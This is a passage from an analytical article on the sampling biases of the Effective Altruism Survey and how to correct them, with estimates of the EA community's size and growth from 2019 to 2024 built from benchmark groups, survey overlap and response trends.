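All these checks reanalyze answers the team already has. Correcting the sample would require information from outside it, and Rethink Priorities has considered several ways to get that information.

One way to correct the sample is to use groups whose make-up is known. Suppose that women are 20% of the people at an EA Global conference but only 10% of the conference-goers who take the survey, and the rest are men. Rethink Priorities suggests giving the women a double weight. To match the conference exactly, the men would also need a weight of 0.89, so each woman would count 2.25 times as much as each man. This method is sound for conference-goers, as long as the women who answered resemble the women who didn't.

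The analysts would then apply similar weights to other groups where they expect the same pattern, which is the risky step. If they applied the weights from this invented example to the entire 2020 sample, the male share would fall from 70.5% to 53%. Almost all of this change would depend on the assumption that women who don't go to conferences avoid the survey as much as women who go.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, published registration data from about a year and a half of events. Women and non-binary people made up between 32% and 40% of attendees, compared with about 29% of respondents to the 2020 survey. Moss pointed out that the attendees were younger and more often students, and that students in the survey were slightly more likely to be women. To get a usable weight, someone would have to compare the attendees with survey respondents who had been to the same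 events.

The team could also draw a random sample from a known group, such as the subscribers to a newsletter, and pay people enough that nearly all of them answer. The 2014 attempt with the EA Facebook group, which offered only a prize draw, got few replies. In 2020, Open Phil (Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement) offered 242 people $200 each for a survey that took two to three hours, and 217 of them, or about 90%, responded. If half of those respondents held some view, the share among all 242 would have to be between 45% and 55%, whatever the other 25 thought. A paid random sample would give the EA Survey a benchmark for one group, but not for the community, because newsletter subscribers and Forum users aren't typical of it. Moss says the same of the Facebook group today, which is one reason the team hasn't repeated the 2014 exercise.

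Respondent-driven sampling was designed for populations that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Douglas Heckathorn described it in 2004. A few initial participants recruit others, who then recruit more, and the researchers record how well connected each person is. Someone who knows twenty members of the group is much easier to reach than someone who knows one, so the researchers give the well-connected person less weight in the estimates. Under certain conditions, the estimates become unbiased as the sample grows, whoever the first participants were.

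Rethink Priorities doesn't have the data on social networks that this requires, and worries that relying on referrals could make the sample more skewed. Referrals also can't reach people who have no connections to the community. A lawyer commenting on the EA Forum said that from 2013 to 2017 he donated and considered himself an effective altruist but had no contact with the community. He also said he often met other lawyers who gave to EA charities but saw no reason to get involved.

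In principle, a pollster could study effective altruists by questioning a large random sample of adults and picking out the effective altruists among them. Rethink Priorities did something close to this in April 2022. It asked 6,130 Americans, recruited through the online platform Prolific and weighted to match the US population, whether they had heard of effective altruism and what they thought it meant. About 150 plausibly knew what it was. Between one and three seemed to have any real engagement with it, judging by details they happened to mention, such as knowing about 80,000 Hours.

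At that rate, researchers would have to question between one and three million people to find 500 engaged effective altruists. And if one respondent in a thousand claimed by mistake to be an effective altruist, a sample of about 6,000 people would contain about six false ones, more than the number of real ones.

The screening survey is more informative about who has heard of effective altruism. On the stricter of two standards, 3.0% of men and 2.1% of women had heard of it, so about 59% of the Americans who know of it are men. The EA Survey's samples are about 70% men. Either men are more likely to get involved once they have heard of effective altruism, or they are more likely to take the EA Survey, and it isn't possible to tell which from these figures.

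### Surveys of other groups of effective altruists

Other organisations have also surveyed effective altruists, but their results are not necessarily a good check on the EA Survey. Open Phil's 2020 survey had an excellent response rate, but it was by invitation only. Advisers recommended people who did or wanted to do longtermist work, whose careers they considered especially valuable, and whom they mostly became aware of after mid-2017. Open Phil expected to have missed many people its advisers didn't know. It also published "weighted" results, but the weights reflect guesses about how much good each person's career will do and do not correct the sample.

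Differences between the two surveys can still make sense considering how respondents were selected. About 2% of Open Phil's respondents first encountered these ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey. Podcasts had become a common route only recently, and Open Phil's respondents had first heard of effective altruism in 2015, on average. Among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017, 3% first encountered the ideas through a podcast.

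A disagreement with AE Studio, a company that does AI alignment research, was harder to settle. In 2024 it surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and promised a $40 donation for each respondent. The respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

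Moss objected that the EA Survey shows the opposite for active people. Its highly engaged respondents favour AI risk and biosecurity, as do the more than 500 who work at EA organisations, so a sample of active people should have supported AI risk more strongly than the EA Survey's sample did. AE Studio replied that it had asked a different question. Its respondents could call every cause "promising", whereas the EA Survey asks how to prioritise resources. Moss accepted that this might explain part of the gap, and AE Studio said it would trust the EA Survey's results more when deciding what to do. That seems reasonable because the EA Survey has a more precise question and a larger sample, although there is no outside benchmark for active effective altruists either.

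The EA Forum's user survey had better benchmarks, because the site records what its users do. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) describes 609 responses, which Rethink Priorities helped to weight. People who post, comment and visit often were much more likely to respond, according to the site's records. This is direct evidence, at least for one website, that surveys of effective altruists attract the most active people. Correcting for this lowered estimates such as the share of users who had applied for a job because of the Forum.

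The site has no such records of gender or engagement with effective altruism, so the analysts weighted the responses to match the Forum members in the 2020 EA Survey. If that survey had too many men or too many highly engaged people among its Forum members, the weighted Forum results do too. The weighting makes the two surveys agree on gender and engagement, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

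## Estimating the size and growth of the community

The EA Survey reaches only some effective altruists, but an analyst who knows roughly what share of a group took the survey, called the sampling rate, can estimate the group's size by dividing the number of respondents by that rate. If 400 people responded and they were 40% of the community, the community has about 1,000 members. David Moss applied this method to the 2019 survey in a June 2020 post for Rethink Charity.

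To find the sampling rate, he needed groups whose size he could learn from somewhere other than the survey. He used three main benchmarks.

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who answered a poll | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| EA Forum members | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Local group members | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |

The staff belonged to a Slack workspace used by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The Forum figure of 1,522 is the number of accounts that viewed at least one post in the six months before May 2020. The local group figure is the sum of organisers' estimates of their regular attendees, meaning people who came to a quarter of events or to one every two months. Moss looked separately at five of the largest local groups and got similar rates.

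Most people in these groups are highly engaged (level 4 or 5 on the survey's scale), so Moss estimated that 40% of all highly engaged people took the survey. The survey had 926 highly engaged respondents, which implies a total of 2,315 highly engaged people.

He had no benchmark for moderately engaged people (level 3), and expected fewer of them to respond. His figures imply that 733 did. If this was 30% of them, there are 2,443 at level 3 and 4,758 people in the community overall. If it was 10%, there are 7,330 at level 3 and 9,645 overall. Moss put ranges for the sampling rates into a simulation and got an average of about 6,500 people, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000. (The body of the post gives the lower end as 4,500, presumably because the simulation returns slightly different values each time.)

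He left out levels 1 and 2. Millions of people have visited GiveWell's website, and the survey reaches far less than 1% of people with that little involvement.

### How much the estimate depends on the assumptions

The staff poll had only 28 respondents. Even if they were a random sample of highly engaged effective altruists, the true response rate to the EA Survey could plausibly be from 24% to 58%, which would put the highly engaged population between about 1,600 and 3,900. People who answer a poll at work are probably more likely to answer the EA Survey, so the rate among all staff may have been below 39%.

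The other two benchmarks have larger numbers but mismatched definitions. The 613 Forum members are people who called themselves members, while the 1,522 are accounts that opened a post in a six-month period. Moss noted that the Forum may have been smaller when the survey ran, eight months earlier, which would put the true rate above 40%. But some of the 613 may not have opened a post in those six months, which would lower the rate. The count of Forum users also depends heavily on the threshold for activity. In the year to September 2023, 13,700 people logged in to the Forum, 8,500 were active on three or more days, and 5,700 were active on ten or more.

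Moss suspected that organisers of local groups had rounded up their attendance, which would make the true rate higher than 43%. But the true rate could also be lower, because the 2,124 attendees include only groups whose organisers answered a separate survey, and some of the 907 respondents may belong to a group without attending regularly.

The close agreement between the benchmarks is therefore partly luck. The benchmarks also overlap, since the same person can work at CEA, read the Forum and attend a local group. The organisers advertise the survey through the Forum and local groups, so highly engaged people outside these channels probably respond less often.

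The table shows Moss's total under different sampling rates.

| Rate for highly engaged people | Level 3 at 30% | Level 3 at 20% | Level 3 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,295 | 5,517 | 9,182 |
| 40% | 4,758 | 5,980 | 9,645 |
| 30% | 5,530 | 6,752 | 10,417 |

Lowering the rate for highly engaged people from 50% to 30% adds about 1,200 people. Lowering the level 3 rate from 30% to 10% adds about 4,900, and lowering it to 5% brings the total to almost 17,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the level 3 rate, for which Moss had no data.

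The local group figures suggest that a 10% response rate is too low for moderately engaged people who belong to a group, if the attendance figure is about right. About 68% of the 907 group members in the survey were highly engaged, which leaves 288 who were not. Even if every highly engaged group member in the world had responded, those 288 would have come from about 1,500 people, a rate of 19%. The 10% rate could still be correct for people who listen to podcasts and never meet another effective altruist.

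In January 2022, Moss wrote that his interval had been too wide. He had given too much weight to the possibility that highly engaged people in general responded at a higher rate than members of any of his benchmark groups, so the smaller estimates of the community's size were less likely than he had implied. This is a good reason to raise the lower end of the interval, but it has little effect on the upper end, which depends on level 3.

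### Whether Giving What We Can members count

David Denkenberger, a commenter on the EA Forum, had used a different benchmark, the membership of Giving What We Can. The organization had 4,400 members, and 843 respondents to the 2018 EA Survey said they belonged to it, which is 19% of the membership. If the same share of all effective altruists took the survey, there were about 13,000 effective altruists.

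Moss thought this was a poor benchmark because many people who have taken the pledge aren't involved in the community and may not identify with it. Denkenberger replied that people used to consider pledgers the "gold standard" for effective altruists. He would put them at level 3 or 4 at least, and cared more about what people do than what they call themselves. Moss agreed that donating may do more good than joining a community, but said it doesn't make someone a member. As a test, he suggested telling a donor that many effective altruists believe something and seeing if the answer is "What's that?" or "Why should I care?"

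The two estimates are closer than they look because they cover different groups. Denkenberger's applies to all of the roughly 2,500 people who identified with effective altruism in the survey, whereas Moss counted only the 1,659 at levels 3 to 5. Dividing 1,659 by 19% gives about 8,700, which is within Moss's interval. Moss's own estimate of 6,500 implies that 26% of active people responded. If pledgers who are active in the community responded at the same rate, the 843 respondents represent about 3,300 people, and about a quarter of Giving What We Can's members are outside the community, which seems plausible.

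Looser definitions give much larger numbers. EdoArad (2019) asked for estimates in *What is the size of the EA community?*, and one reader started from the $42 million that GiveWell had received from people giving $1 million or less. That would mean 8,400 donors if they gave $5,000 each, or 56,000 if they gave $750, the median donation in the EA Survey. EdoArad pointed out that the calculation needs the mean, $9,761, which gives only about 4,300. GiveWell's records are more reliable than these guesses, and Moss cites a count of more than 24,000 donors in 2017. Another reader noted that the EA Facebook group had 17,571 members. None of these figures contradicts Moss's own estimate, because a person can give to a malaria charity or join a Facebook group without being even moderately engaged.

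### Growth while responses fall

Using the same method in consecutive years gives an estimate of growth. Moss estimated that the survey reached about 40% of highly engaged people in 2019 and 35% in 2020. The number of highly engaged respondents was about the same in both years, or slightly higher in 2020. If 926 respondents are 35% of the highly engaged population instead of 40%, that population is 2,646 instead of 2,315, which is 14% larger.

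Almost all of this growth comes from the fall in the estimated sampling rate. If the true rate in 2020 was 37.5%, growth was 7%, and if it was still 40%, there was none. Benchmarks this rough can easily be off by a few percentage points (in a poll of 28 people, one person's answer changes the result by 3.6 points). Moss considered the growth in the number of less engaged people much less certain still.

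Ben Todd relied on this result in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, published in July 2021. He estimated that there were 7,400 active members and 2,600 "committed" ones. Both estimates are Moss's 2019 figures increased by 14%, so they don't independently confirm Moss's figures. To get 7,400, Todd had to assume that level 3 grew as fast as levels 4 and 5. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the community hadn't grown in 2020. In mid-2020 he had made about six other estimates of annual growth in committed members, ranging from 0% to 30%, with a central guess of 20%. He equated 20% with 900 more people a year, although 20% of 2,315 is only about 460.

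Growth in the number of highly engaged people is also a poor measure of current recruitment, because it could continue for a while after recruitment stopped. As 80,000 Hours notes, people often take several years to go from hearing about effective altruism to filling in the survey. They take longer to become highly engaged. In the 2019 survey, only about ten of the highly engaged respondents had joined that year, compared with about 30 in 2018 and 60 in 2017.

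### The drop in responses in 2020

The 14% fall in valid responses between 2019 and 2020 led to an argument on the EA Forum about whether the movement was shrinking. One commenter attributed the drop to general fatigue during the pandemic, and pointed out that Forum activity, the number of local groups and the number of GiveWell donors had all risen. Another replied that the drop was still some evidence of shrinkage. A third thought membership was stable or growing slightly, but was convinced by signs of stagnation, including web traffic, Google searches and attendance at meetups for non-students.

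Moss blamed the fall in responses on the length of the questionnaire. The organisers had told people that the 2019 survey would take two to three times as long as the 2018 one, and the 2020 survey twice as long. Responses began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and in 2020 they fell across most referrers, including some that had promoted the survey as much as before. If the population had stayed the same and the sampling rate had dropped from 40% to 35%, the 2,513 responses of 2019 would have become 2,199, close to the actual 2,166.

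A commenter suggested comparing how many people clicked on the survey link with how many finished. If the survey's length was to blame, as many people as before should click but fewer should finish, whereas if the movement was shrinking, fewer should click. Moss replied that this wouldn't work because the first page stated the length, so a long survey would also put people off starting.

The next survey was a better test of the effect of length. In *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, Moss and Sleegers (2022) said the questionnaire was substantially shorter and that testers had finished it in ten minutes or less. They also extended the deadline from 1 December to 31 December. The survey got 3,567 responses, the most ever, as one would expect if length had been holding people back.

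The community had probably grown as well. About 55% of the 2022 sample was highly engaged, or roughly 1,800 people after allowing for skipped questions. If there were still only 2,315 highly engaged people, more than three-quarters of them would have responded. A more believable response rate of 60% would put the number of highly engaged people at about 3,000. This estimate is rough, since nobody seems to have published a sampling rate or a size estimate based on the 2022 or 2024 surveys. In 2024, people writing about the size of the community were still quoting the 2019 figures.

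### The drop between 2022 and 2024

The number of respondents fell by about 40% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. One reader of the 2024 results suspected that many left-wing members had quit because of the movement's scandals. The biggest scandal was the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. The 2022 survey was already open when FTX collapsed, so it probably included many people who left later.

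*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction with the community fell slightly, from 6.99 on a ten-point scale at the end of 2022 to 6.77 about a year later. The real fall may have been larger, because very unhappy people may have stopped answering surveys. One commenter noticed that more people were giving ratings of 3 to 5, yet almost nobody was giving a 1 any more.

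The other possibility is that a smaller share of the community responded. Survey length can't explain this, since both surveys took about ten minutes, but a change in publicity might. In 2022, 743 people came through 80,000 Hours, half the size of the later drop. Without a referrer breakdown for 2024, nobody outside the survey team can tell whether far fewer people came that way. Highly engaged people made up about 57% of the 2024 sample, hardly more than in 2022, so the number of highly engaged respondents also fell by about 40%. If the number of highly engaged people in the community didn't change, the share of them who responded must have fallen by the same proportion, for example from 50% to 30%. That would be a much bigger fall than Moss estimated for 2020.

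The comparison also depends on the baseline year. The 2024 total is only 4% below the number of valid responses in 2020, and the roughly 1,100 highly engaged respondents in 2024 outnumber the 926 in 2019. These figures would fit a community that grew until 2022 and then lost some members, or one that kept its members but had an unusually high response rate in 2022.

As a separate measure, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports "moderate decreases" in the number of people engaging with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20–25% in 2025 at each level of engagement. It aims for another 10–15% in 2026. CEA also reports that use of the EA Forum declined continuously for two years and stabilised in 2025. So the community probably did become less active between the two surveys, but a 40% loss of members would be hard to reconcile with moderate decreases in engagement.

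The growth in 2025 came after the 2024 survey, so the earlier drop may still have been real. The growth also doesn't measure a rise in membership. CEA counted 58,000 people "exploring" effective altruism in 2025, up from 47,000, but someone can qualify by viewing three pages of a website. CEA also decides how many events to hold and how much to advertise them. In 2025 it ran nine EA Summits, up from three, and did more email marketing for EA Global.

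Neither source has much information on people who drift away from the community's institutions but keep its ideas. One former CEA employee wrote in 2026 that none of the long-standing effective altruists they knew belonged to a local group, and only a handful were active on the Forum. Such people are unlikely to see the survey or appear in CEA's figures, even if they still give away a tenth of their income.

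### Following the same people

Moss checked whether left-wing members had quit by looking at people who took both surveys. The survey team can link someone's answers across years if the person logs in or gives the same email address. Just over 90% of respondents in each year gave enough information to link their answers.

Of the 1,013 trackable respondents who described themselves as left-wing in the 2022 survey, 228 responded again in 2024. Of these, 154 (68%) still described themselves as left-wing and 61 (27%) now chose centre-left. Only 7 of 292 centre-left respondents had moved the other way. If people were picking between neighbouring labels at random, the moves in the two directions would be more equal. So a good part of the fall in the left-wing share came from people who stayed in the sample and changed how they described themselves.

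There is some sign that left-wing respondents were more likely to drop out than those on the centre-left, although Moss saw none. In 2024 the team couldn't find 77.5% of left-wing respondents, against 72.8% of the centre-left, so people on the left were about a sixth less likely to reappear. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for this gap. Departures may therefore explain some of the change too. The few respondents on the right and centre-right disappeared most often (67 out of 79).

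Across all political views, about 77% of the trackable 2022 respondents were missing from the 2024 survey. Many of them may still be effective altruists who didn't take the survey or used another email address. If a random 40% of the community took each survey, about 60% of the first group would be missing from the second even if nobody had left. The people who reappeared may also be more engaged or more satisfied, so their changes of opinion may not be typical.

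The overlap between the surveys gives another rough estimate of the community's size, using the method ecologists use to count fish. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. About 730 of the roughly 1,870 trackable respondents in 2024, or 39%, had also responded in 2022. If the 3,200 trackable respondents in 2022 were 39% of the community, it had about 8,200 members. The true number could be higher, because keen people tend to answer both surveys, which increases the overlap. It could also be lower, because some people joined, left or changed their email addresses between the surveys, which reduces the overlap.
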